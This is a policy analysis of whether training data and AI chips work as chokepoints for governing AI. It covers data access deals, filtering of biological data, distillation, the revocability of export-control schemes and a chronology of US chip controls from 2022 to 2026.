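A discussion site such as Reddit can restrict access to its users' posts by requiring visitors to log in, limiting how many pages each account reads and charging for bulk access. Reddit began charging heavy users of its data interface in 2023, and Reuters reported the next year that Google had agreed to pay about $60 million a year for Reddit's content. Some AI developers own large platforms, as Google owns YouTube and Meta owns Facebook, and these owners have less reason to sell data to rivals. Copies of old posts circulate widely, so a platform's power comes from controlling new ones, such as programmers' discussions of software released since the last copy was made. A developer that one platform turns away can often find similar discussions on another.

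Publishers can admit one developer and exclude the rest. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that several newspapers, including the *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *Bild* and *Le Monde*, had allowed OpenAI's crawlers while barring other popular ones, which the researchers attribute to licensing agreements. A rival cannot lawfully get those articles, but it can license another newspaper's coverage of the same events.

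Books are hard to withhold because anyone can buy one. Anthropic bought print books in bulk, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that training AI models on the books was fair use, which needs no permission from the author, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library out of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. One district court's ruling does not settle the law, but under this reasoning authors can make a developer pay for a copy but cannot stop it from training on that copy.

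### Human annotation and Scale AI

Annotation companies have an organised workforce rather than a stock of files. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, one of the largest of them, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale also worked for Meta's competitors. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's biggest customer, had expected to pay the company about $200 million that year and now planned to stop working with it. OpenAI also stopped using Scale, although it had begun reducing its orders before the deal.

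Scale had not refused to serve anyone, but customers left because they feared Meta would learn from their instructions to annotators what they were training their next models to do. This is a commercial version of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. The customers could leave because other companies, including Surge AI and Turing, offered the same service. Surge reportedly had higher revenue than Scale in 2024. Annotators can also work elsewhere, so even a company that dominated this market would struggle to deny others their labour for long.

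### User interactions and training environments

A company that runs a popular chatbot or coding assistant sees what people ask for, which answers they correct and which suggestions they accept. Outsiders cannot crawl these records, and the company has no need to release them. A competitor can collect similar records only by attracting users, which takes time and a product good enough to keep them. Public collections such as WildChat, which has about a million conversations, go out of date and record the use of older models. Paid testers can imitate users but may not have the same problems as people who depend on the product for work.

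These records also give developers a way around the restrictions on web text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that a site may block a company's training crawler but still admit the program that fetches pages when a user asks for them. If the company then trains on its users' conversations, its training data can include the text the site tried to withhold. *Get In, Decide, Prove* cites network data in which fetching at users' request grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. Courts have not settled what a site may do about programs that act for its customers. In August 2026 an American appeals court lifted an injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent that operated inside customers' accounts.

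A reinforcement-learning environment is a set of tasks and a way of scoring a model's attempts. For example, a model may have to fix a bug in a program, and the program's own tests check the fix. Developers build many environments themselves and buy others from specialist firms, and both developers and firms can keep their environments private. But a competitor does not need the same ones, because public software projects supply many bugs with tests attached, and in August 2025 Prime Intellect opened a public library where anyone can share environments. An environment built around a bank's internal systems would be harder to reproduce.

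### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Most public datasets are easy to obtain because a few websites host them. The main one is Hugging Face, whose users have shared at least 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, agreed to buy the site in September 2026 for $12.9 billion. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) quotes a promise by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to build on the site or deploy models through it. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reported that the Justice Department had asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI.

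As the site's owner, Nvidia could remove a dataset, charge for it or slow its delivery. It could not delete copies that other people had already downloaded, and whoever published the dataset could upload it somewhere else. For a popular dataset, the interruption might last days. An obscure one could vanish if nobody had kept a copy. Many developers would also have to rewrite programs that fetch files from the site automatically. Nvidia would have more influence over new material, because people publish where the users already are. It could also learn which companies download what, including those that use rival chips. Owning the site would give Nvidia a useful market position, but a much weaker one than it has in chips, because public files are easy to move.

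### Sensitive scientific data and the case for governing data

Laboratories, hospitals and governments hold scientific data that they have never published or that they release only under conditions. GISAID, the main database of influenza and coronavirus genomes, is open only to users who identify themselves and agree not to share the data with others. Some of this data could help a model design a dangerous pathogen, and several proposals for governing AI through data focus on it.

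*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) argues that thresholds based on training compute or model size miss small models made capable by the right data. In one of its examples, a model with 170 million weights scored 81.7 on a test of marking the part of a picture that a phrase describes, while a Google model with 3 billion scored 73.4. The comparison supports the paper's objection to size thresholds, but it does not isolate the effect of data, because the two models also differ in design.

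They also argue that a model that has never seen a person's social security number cannot reveal it. Governments already have laws on personal information, classified material and images of child abuse, and could extend them to training data without first defining a "frontier" model. Developers would filter out hazardous material and document what remained. Filtering would happen before anyone used compute for training, whereas safety training tries to suppress knowledge the model already has.

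In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and others tested the idea on biological weapons in a paper called *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with documents about dangerous biology removed. To find these documents, they used a list of keywords and then had another model check the ones it flagged. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models whose only safeguards were added after training.

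A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues anticipate this, and count whatever a model reads during use as part of its data. They also describe a harder problem, which they call derivation. A model that has read ordinary physics and chemistry textbooks may work out how to build a rocket that none of them describes. Filtering cannot remove every harmless fact that a more capable model might use to reconstruct a dangerous one. Results from a 6.9-billion-weight model give little idea of how often a much larger model would succeed.

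Filtering gave less protection in a model of DNA. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Another group later trained the published model further on publicly available genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans, and it recovered some of the missing ability. Anyone who wants to undo a filter needs the removed data, so filtering works best when those data are hard to get. Biosecurity researchers writing in *Science* in early 2026 proposed restricting access to a small part of new biological data, such as measurements that link changes in a virus to how easily it spreads. Most biological data would stay open.

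Filtering also depends on the developer's cooperation. It can stop users of a published model from extracting what the developer left out, but a developer that wants the dangerous ability will not filter. The only safeguard then is for whoever holds the data to withhold it from that developer.

Other proposals would use data to secure a share of AI's benefits. Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, treat public training data as a resource that many people built together, including Wikipedia's editors and the users of discussion sites. In return, they want companies to disclose their datasets, help pay for independent monitoring and contribute high-quality data. People who supply data for specialised training might also own part of the resulting model. Huang and Siddarth warn that otherwise contributors may stop writing, or people may stop visiting the sites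 once a chatbot answers their questions. The resulting shortage of new text would be a bottleneck rather than a chokepoint, because the contributors are too many and too scattered to enforce conditions by refusing together.

### Synthetic data and training on other models' outputs

The main objection to using data as leverage over AI developers is that they can make substitutes. Huang and Siddarth cite a 2022 forecast that high-quality training text would run out by 2026. Developers were still releasing better models in late 2026, so either the forecast was too pessimistic or they had found other sources.

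One source is synthetic data, meaning examples that a model or another program generates. In mathematics and programming, a model can write a problem, attempt it many times and keep the answers that pass a check. Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs and so benefits from data it never had. In 2025 DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1, and trained smaller models on them. One of these, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same starting model, without R1's examples, the resulting model solved 47.0%.

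A developer can then withhold access to the larger model by closing a customer's account. OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from the coding assistant Cursor in November 2026, after SpaceX bought the company behind it. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI could not be sure that SpaceX would keep to its contract. Customers that hide their identity are harder to cut off. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

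Synthetic data also have limits. In a study published in *Nature* in 2024, researchers trained a series of models, each only on the output of the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and the text eventually became nonsense. Later experiments largely avoided this by keeping the original human text in the mixture. A more lasting limit is that a model cannot generate a measurement nobody has made. It can write a million new algebra problems, and a program can check the answers. But to find out how a particular mutation affects a virus, someone has to do the laboratory work. Otherwise the model has to infer the effect from related experiments, and it may be wrong.

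Gupta and colleagues accept that their case depends on models needing a lot of data. They assume that researchers are still far from shrinking a dataset to a few examples without losing what models can learn from it, and say that their proposal would need to be reconsidered if that changed.

### Which kinds of data are chokepoints

Most kinds of data are not chokepoints, because a developer that one holder refuses can find a way around it.

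| Kind of data | Who can refuse it | What a refused developer can use | Chokepoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text already copied | Nobody | The copies | No |
| New web text | Site owners, or Cloudflare for many of them | Other sites, undeclared crawlers, users' requests | Not at present |
| New posts on a platform | The platform | Other platforms, old posts | Rarely |
| News archives and books | Publishers, by law | Other publishers, bought copies | No |
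| Human annotation | Annotation companies | Competing companies, model-written examples | No |
| User interactions | The company that runs the service | Its own users, paid testers, public collections | For some purposes |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Whoever built them | Newly built or public ones | Rarely |
| Unpublished scientific measurements | The laboratory, database or government | New experiments, uncertain inference | Often |

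Among the commercial kinds of data, user interactions come closest to being fully withholdable, because their holder can refuse everyone access and a newcomer may need years to gain a comparable number of users. But the established developers each have their own, so withholding protects them from newcomers more than from one another. Withholding matters less for general training, because web text and synthetic examples cover much of the same material.

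Unpublished scientific measurements fit the definition best when repeating the experiment takes rare samples, a specialised laboratory or several years. A government could also restrict them without affecting most of the data developers use. But a laboratory that refuses data to nearly everyone must still share them with some colleagues, and a single copy on a public site would permanently end its control. If a chip reaches a forbidden buyer, by contrast, the supplier can still withhold further chips.

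## The argument that concentrated control makes governance revocable

A supplier that withholds chips from a buyer can later change its mind, and so can the government that regulates the supplier. Anyone who relied on the restriction then needs someone else to impose it, but there may be no one who can if a single company or state dominates the supply.

### What revocable means

A governance scheme is revocable if one holder can end it alone, before others can replace that holder's contribution. A denial scheme keeps an input from certain actors or uses, as the American chip controls do, and the holder ends it by supplying them. An access scheme guarantees an input to certain actors, such as allied governments or university researchers, and the holder ends it by cutting them off. Others can preserve a denial scheme by withholding supplies at another step in the supply chain, or an access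 scheme by providing the input themselves.

A holder may have the power to revoke governance for decades without using it. Like dominance, this power depends on how long it would take to replace the compute or data the holder controls, and on who would be waiting for the replacement.

Schemes can also fail while the holder still supports them. In evasion, the target gets the input despite the holder's refusal, as Chinese buyers did with diverted chips. Ansari points out that the American controls assume, but do not provide, the ability to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power.

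A scheme becomes outdated if the refusal still works but the input matters less. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that large training runs will remain necessary for progress in AI, but questions how far they are still the key chokepoint. Under capture, the rules stay in force, but a company they were meant to restrain gains influence over the officials who apply them. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a company the means and the motive to acquire political power.

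Lawful repeal overlaps with revocation, but the two differ in how many parties have to agree. President Trump acted lawfully when he revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, and he needed nobody's consent. Repealing the EU's AI Act would require both the European Parliament and the Council of member governments to agree. But a foreign government that relies on American export controls sees little difference between a president's order and an act of Congress, because one state makes both decisions and the foreign government has no vote in either.

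The usual remedies for evasion, such as more inspections, depend on the holder's willingness to carry them out, as does updating an old threshold. Neither helps if the holder itself wants the scheme to end.

### The five premises

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) make a large part of this argument for one case, foreign access to the leading AI models. In June 2026 the US government required the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to such models is becoming part of national cyber defence and "can now be revoked". They write mainly about countries that lose a service, but a government that relies on Washington to keep chips from a dangerous developer can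 lose that safeguard in the same way, and is just as dependent as a government that relies on Washington for its own chips.

Other writers supply parts of the argument. Akimitsu writes that whoever controls an input nobody else can supply in effect controls whatever requires it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) observes that export controls, sanctions and platform concentration have shown that outsiders can restrict a region's access to compute. The premises below are a reconstruction from these and similar works.

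1. The scheme gets its force from control of an input.
2. One holder dominates the supply of that input.
3. The holder can withdraw without anyone else's consent.
4. Nobody else can replace what it withdraws within the time that matters.
5. The holder's interests may change.

The conclusion is that the scheme lasts only while the holder wants it to. The first four premises are enough to show that the scheme is revocable, and the fifth is the reason to worry about that. The argument does not imply that the holder will withdraw. Even a scheme certain to end in ten years may still be worth having until then.

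### How far schemes depend on one holder

Many AI rules do not depend on control of compute or data for their enforcement. The EU uses a compute threshold to decide which models face the AI Act's strictest duties, but it enforces those duties with fines and can order a model off its market. It would keep those powers if the US government changed its policy on chips.

The more ambitious international proposals are more exposed to defection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that a council convened under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations should set the rules on who may buy advanced chips and how many, while national export agencies issue or deny the licences. The council could not refuse licences itself, so if the agency in the main chip-designing country ignored the rules, the council could do little except protest or ask other exporters to act.

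The premise that one holder dominates also looks doubtful for a supply chain with Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean, Japanese and American holders. The United States can make many of them refuse a customer, because its rules cover foreign goods made with American technology, but it has less power to make them supply one. Even if Washington lifted all its restrictions on sales to China, the Dutch government could still withhold licences for EUV machines. The premise is therefore stronger for finished AI chips, most of which American companies design, than for the machines that make them.

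Others may also replace what the holder withdraws. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* says that the American controls appear to have made China redouble its investment in chipmaking, and that they will no longer work as intended if China develops its own leading-edge industry. A second supplier helps an access scheme because customers no longer depend on the first. But it makes a scheme meant to deny China chips useless, so it no longer matters whether Washington revokes that scheme.

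Replacement is also slow, though the delay depends on the step in the chain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the best chips are hard to stockpile, so a customer cannot easily protect itself by buying early. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that restrictions on AI models may eventually fail, as American restrictions on encryption did in the 1990s. But they argue that such restrictions fail slowly, and that a country shut out for months or years suffers real harm in the meantime.

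### Leaving a treaty

States can leave almost any treaty, but a chip agreement would be especially revocable by a dominant exporter, because its departure would also deprive the other members of their means of enforcement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice. When North Korea announced its departure in 2003, the other members remained bound, and countries that sold nuclear equipment could still refuse to sell it to North Korea. A chip agreement would survive an importing country's departure in much the same way, because the exporters could still refuse to sell that country chips.

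Farrell and Newman begin their article with an example of such a state leaving an agreement. In May 2018 the United States withdrew from the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme and reimposed sanctions, many of them on foreign companies, whether or not they had a presence in America. European allies protested and stayed in the agreement, but they could not deliver the trade that Iran expected in return because their companies feared losing access to the American financial system.

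A treaty could require members to give notice before leaving, so that the others have time to prepare. Three months would be enough to find another supplier of annotation work, for example, but far too little to build a chip factory.

### Law, reputation and lost revenue

The most serious objection is to the fifth premise, that a holder's interests may change. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that once an international regime controls advanced chips, states will have a reason to take part whether or not they agreed with it at first, because they will want to keep their access to chips. This is plausible for importers, but the state that grants the access has no such reason, because it can leave and keep its chips. The paper attributes chip-producing states' participation in the present controls to their shared concern about China's capabilities and to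 the politics of their alliances with the United States, either of which could change after an election.

A holder might still keep its word because breaking it would be illegal or against its interests. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) examines this problem through English kings who wanted to borrow money. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year was up, he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal and demanded a renewal. The Crown demanded further renewals and did not repay the lenders until 1628.

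North and Weingast describe two ways in which a ruler can make a promise believable. One is to build a reputation for keeping promises, since a king who defaults today may find no lenders tomorrow. In the simplest models of this kind, the ruler keeps the promise if

gain from breaking it < b × δ / (1 − δ)

where b is what the ruler gains each year from being trusted, and δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the ruler gives to next year compared with this year. If δ is 0.9, a good reputation is worth nine times b. If a war threatens the throne and δ falls to 0.5, it is worth only b. A king who could gain five times b by defaulting would therefore repay in peacetime and default during the war.

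North and Weingast find a long history of rulers defaulting under the strain of major wars. Rulers also turned on their lenders after finding new ones. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were lending on a larger scale. The same reasoning suggests that reputation would only weakly restrain a government that thought it was losing a race for decisive AI capabilities, which is when other countries would most need it to keep its promises.

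The other way is for the ruler to accept constraints that make it impossible to break the promise. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans or raise new taxes, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament assigned particular taxes to the interest on each new long-term loan. The Bank of England, founded in 1694, handled the government's loans and would have had to stop payments at once if the government stopped paying it interest. The arrangement was self-enforcing because both sides gained from it. The king got enough money to fight France, and he knew that Parliament's supporters had already dethroned two of his predecessors. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, which North and Weingast take as evidence that lenders now trusted the government.

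Sussman and Yafeh dispute that evidence in a reply with the same main title, *Constitutions and Commitment*. They show that the risk premium on British government debt, the extra interest that lenders demand for the chance of default, stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688. Interest rates kept moving with wars and political instability. Lenders evidently did not regard the new institutions as a guarantee of repayment, even if they lent far more than before. The finding weakens the claim that constitutional limits quickly made borrowing cheap, but it does not affect the point that a king who needs Parliament's consent cannot default on his own.

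American export controls contain few limits of that kind. In May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the previous government's worldwide rules on chips and model weights. Three months earlier, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* had judged those rules to "have survived into the Trump era". Woodward and Rogoyski note that the legal authority remained and that the Commerce Department used it for the order to Anthropic in June 2026. The executive could therefore loosen controls one year and tighten them the next without a vote in Congress. Congress could require its own consent for such changes, which would protect other countries if a president changed his mind, but not if Congress did. Foreign governments have no leverage comparable to Parliament's control over the king's income, except where they supply something the United States needs. Chips that required several parties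 to approve a large training run might give those governments a technical veto.

Satellite navigation shows how other states have judged American assurances. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou, and Russia restored GLONASS, together spending tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski say these states duplicated GPS because "assurances are never fully credible", even among allies. Europe also wanted its own space industry, so distrust does not explain the whole cost of Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the problem to be worse for AI, because the companies that own the models have legal obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

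Lost revenue restrains a holder only in access schemes, where a company that cuts off a paying customer loses money. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that a growing share of American AI developers' revenue comes from abroad. But in June 2026 the government gave the order and Anthropic bore the loss, so commercial interest did not prevent the withdrawal. In a denial scheme, the chipmakers a government relies on lose sales by refusing customers, so they have a standing reason to ask it to stop withholding chips.

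### Three ways to defect

A holder defects when it departs from a scheme that relies on it. One way is to stop enforcing the rules. A government might repeal its export controls, grant every licence application, or keep the rules but dismiss the inspectors. Other states can sometimes detect this from trade figures, but they may not notice for some time that a law is no longer enforced. In an access scheme, the equivalent is to stop providing access.

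The holder can also defect by exempting itself. Suppose several states agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10^27 operations, and the state that controls the chips enforces the limit on everyone except its own developers. Those developers then gain an advantage because the limit holds back only their foreign rivals. Outsiders would find this hard to see because it happens inside the holder's own data centres. A company can face a similar temptation. Marciniak points out that the same firms may act as infrastructure providers, model developers, investors and competitors of their own customers, so a cloud company that enforced a training limit would be enforcing it against both its rivals and itself.

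A holder can also keep control of the input and use it for another purpose. Drezner, quoting Farrell and Newman, writes that states with authority over central economic nodes can use them to "compel policy change". Woodward and Rogoyski write that a government that can restore access to AI models for some countries and not others could ask for something in return, such as security commitments, favourable procurement or less technological cooperation with China. They report that the United Arab Emirates accepted terms of this kind in its partnership with the United States. The holder usually has to announce such a use, because a threat works only if the other side knows about it.

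A governance scheme survives a defection if it still constrains the conduct it was meant to constrain. It seldom does once a dominant holder stops enforcing it. If the holder exempts itself, the scheme may still restrain everyone else, but it misses the developers that probably matter most if the exempt ones are the most capable. A holder that uses its control as a bargaining tool may do little damage at first, because it still refuses to supply the original targets, but over time it gives customers a reason to leave. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that severe restrictions on access to AI models, without governed alternatives, will push demand towards providers outside Western regulation, where the holder's conditions no longer apply.

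Some changes of purpose are hard to classify. A government might extend a control from military rivals to commercial ones and sincerely describe both as threats to national security. Whether that is a defection depends on what the participants agreed the control was for, and many schemes are vague about this.

### Who could deny compute to the United States

If the United States exempted itself from a scheme, the other members could restrain it only through inputs it needs from abroad. It needs several, because the steps Akimitsu measured as most concentrated are largely under foreign control.

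Taiwan could act fastest. If it stopped TSMC from exporting finished chips, deliveries to American data centres would drop sharply within weeks, because TSMC's factories in Arizona make only part of what American companies buy. But Taiwan depends on American support against China, so it would be risking its own defence. A Chinese blockade could also cut off shipments, even if Taiwan wanted to keep exporting.

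South Korea could withhold most high-bandwidth memory, but not the share that Micron makes. The Netherlands could stop ASML from delivering and servicing lithography machines. This would take longer to affect the United States, because machines already in factories would keep working for a time. It would also hurt Taiwan and South Korea before it hurt American AI developers, and the United States could retaliate by withholding the American technology in ASML's machines. China could refuse to export gallium, but chipmakers need so little of it that a modest reserve might last while other countries began recovering their own.

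None of these governments could reach the chips already running in the United States, which make up about 72% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate. A cutoff would stop American developers from expanding but still leave them with the largest stock of chips in the world. Its effect would grow each year, because those chips would age and developers have relied on rapid growth in compute.

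*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* asks why chip-producing states would export advanced chips to a "compute haven", a country that undercuts the others' safety rules as a tax haven undercuts their taxes. They would have little reason to supply a small country. If the haven were the United States, though, they would have to refuse a major customer that is also their military ally. Several exporters acting together could do great damage to the American AI industry, but a scheme that relied on this would require much more of them than the present controls do.

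### A calculation with several suppliers

Whether having several independent holders helps depends on the kind of scheme. Suppose an AI chip requires three inputs, with one, one and three suppliers respectively. These numbers resemble lithography, where ASML is the only supplier; packaging, where TSMC does about 90% of the work; and memory, which has three makers. Suppose also that each supplier has a 20% chance of defecting, a figure invented only to illustrate the structure.

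In a denial scheme, defecting means selling to the forbidden buyer. The buyer needs all three inputs, so the scheme holds if every supplier of at least one input refuses. A single supplier refuses with a chance of 0.8, and three all refuse with a chance of 0.8³, or about 0.51. The scheme fails only if the refusal breaks down for all three inputs:

chance that denial holds = 1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.8³) = 0.98

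In an access scheme, defecting means refusing to sell to a customer who was promised supplies. The scheme holds only if the customer can find at least one willing supplier of every input. All three memory makers refuse with a chance of 0.2³, or 0.008, so memory is almost never the problem. The two inputs with one supplier each are:

chance that access holds = (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.2³) = 0.63

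If one government commands all five suppliers and has the same 20% chance of defecting, the suppliers all act together, so each kind of scheme has an 80% chance of holding. Access is then more reliable than with independent suppliers, but denial is much less reliable, because its chance of failing rises from 2% to 20%.

The results also depend on how long the scheme has to last. The last two columns of the table assume a 20% chance of defection each year for five years, with no supplier rejoining.

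| Suppliers of the three inputs | Denial holds, one year | Access holds, one year | Denial holds, five years | Access holds, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 3, independent | 98% | 63% | 56% | 7% |
| 2, 2 and 3, independent | 94% | 91% | 23% | 21% |
| Any number, under one government | 80% | 80% | 33% | 33% |

Adding a second supplier of the two scarcest inputs greatly improves access in the first year and weakens denial very little. Over five years it weakens denial much more, because there are more suppliers that might begin to sell. By then, either kind of scheme would be more likely to hold under one government than with seven independent suppliers.

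Independence means that one supplier's decision does not change the odds for any other, but real suppliers face common pressures. The Dutch and Japanese governments both tightened their controls on chipmaking equipment after the United States urged them to, and they might relax them together if Washington lost interest. If there were a 50% chance that all the suppliers would follow a single government, and they otherwise decided separately, the one-year figures in the first row would become 89% for denial and 72% for access. Suppliers may also react to one another. If a competitor sells to the forbidden buyer, a memory maker may see no point in continuing to lose the business.

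The calculation leaves out smuggling, stockpiles and new suppliers. It also assumes that every supplier can refuse the final buyer, which is not quite true of the chip industry. ASML sells machines to TSMC, not to the companies that buy finished chips from Nvidia. ASML could keep chips from one of those companies only by making TSMC promise not to supply that company, so ASML's refusal is a much weaker backup than the 98% suggests.

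## What happened when governments and companies changed course

Between October 2022 and November 2026, two American administrations tightened controls on AI chips, loosened them and tightened them again. This shows how one dominant holder changed its rules, but nobody can measure the chance that a holder will defect.

| Date | Decision | Effect on access to chips | What stayed in force |
|---|---|---|---|
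| October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Tighter | Earlier blacklists, including Huawei's |
| October 2023 | New performance limits and licences for more countries | Tighter | The 2022 controls, as amended |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing rule, with compliance due in May | Tighter on paper | The 2022 and 2023 controls |
| January 2025 | Revocation of Executive Order 14110 | None (it ended a duty to report) | All export controls |
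| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter | The 2022 and 2023 controls |
| May 2025 | Order not to enforce the worldwide rule | Looser than planned | The 2022 and 2023 controls |
| July 2025 | Permission to sell the H20 to China again | Looser | Limits on faster chips |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of a rule on blacklisted firms' subsidiaries | Looser | The blacklists themselves |
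| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 sales to China | Looser | Presumption of refusal for faster chips |
| November 2026 | Licences for five more countries and for remote access | Tighter | The January 2026 policy on the H200 |

### Who could have stopped the changes

The president or the Commerce Department made all of these decisions, and none needed a vote in Congress. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department list goods, require licences and rule on applications. The Federal Register notice that relaxed the H200 policy, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), cites a section of the Act that exempts such rules from advance notice, public comment and any delay before they take effect. The same section rules out most lawsuits under the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal regulations.

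Congress gave itself the right to see information about licence decisions, but not to veto them. If the chairman or senior minority member of the responsible committee asks, the Commerce Department must hand over licence applications, approvals and the evidence behind them, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*. To reverse a decision, Congress would have to pass a new law, which needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. A committee vote alone does not change the rules. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in January 2026 for a chip licensing bill that the White House opposed.

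### The first controls and the 2023 tightening

BIS introduced the controls on 7 October 2022 to keep China from buying the most capable AI chips or making its own. They covered commercial buyers as well as the military. According to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, China's policy of "military-civil fusion" ties the two so closely that sanctions aimed only at the military would not work.

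A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both its calculating speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that calculated about as fast but exchanged data more slowly. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises BIS for relying too much on the data-exchange limit, since manufacturers could understate the figure or sell chips with adjustable speeds. BIS had also underestimated how much developers could achieve by combining many weaker chips.

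In October 2023 BIS replaced the data-exchange limit. Its main measure is now total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, as did some weaker chips whose TPP was high for their area. Without the area test, a designer could have split one large processor into several small ones that each stayed below the limit.

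Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how the 2023 rules also extended licence requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips to China through them. BIS also tightened its limits on chipmaking equipment, apparently to match those that Japan and the Netherlands had just adopted. Rhodium Group's *All In* calls the package a big bet that foreign companies and governments would eventually stop resisting and align with Washington before China and others could replace American technology.

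BIS was repairing its own scheme when it changed the limits in 2023, so the change was not a defection. But Nvidia had bought and sold under the old limits in good faith, and it lost a product line within a year of designing it. The freedom that let BIS, as the dominant holder, close loopholes quickly also allowed it to open them later.

### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Less than two weeks later, on 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Its reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected the resulting weights and what their safety tests had found. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genomes.

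In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation to make these reports quarterly, but had not finalized it when the administration changed. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Only Congress could have preserved the reporting duty, by writing it into a statute, and it had not done so. Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese suppliers had no part in the reporting and could not have kept it going.

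The revocation did more to end the reporting scheme than any later change did to end the chip controls. Another president could demand the same reports because the Defense Production Act remained, but until then developers had no general federal duty to disclose their training runs. The government could learn from export controls where chips went, but not what developers did with them.

### The worldwide licensing rule

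A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued its rule on AI diffusion, the first to require licences for advanced chips worldwide. It divided countries into three groups. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* counts 19 low-risk destinations that could buy almost freely and 25 embargoed ones, including China, that could buy effectively nothing. Every other country could buy up to a limit. The rule also introduced the first export controls on model weights. It took legal effect at once, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025.

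On 13 May, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The Commerce Department said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation", according to Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. It also thought they would harm relations with countries in the middle group. Some American AI companies had protested against the rule, while others had supported it.

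The older controls on China remained, and BIS added guidance that was in some ways stricter. It warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American law. It also told suppliers to treat a cloud company's training of models for Chinese customers as a warning sign of possible military use.

The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster describes uncertainty throughout that time about the parts that had codified earlier guidance. When BIS removed the rule in November 2026, it kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign chips made with American technology. It deleted the control on model weights, which it had never enforced.

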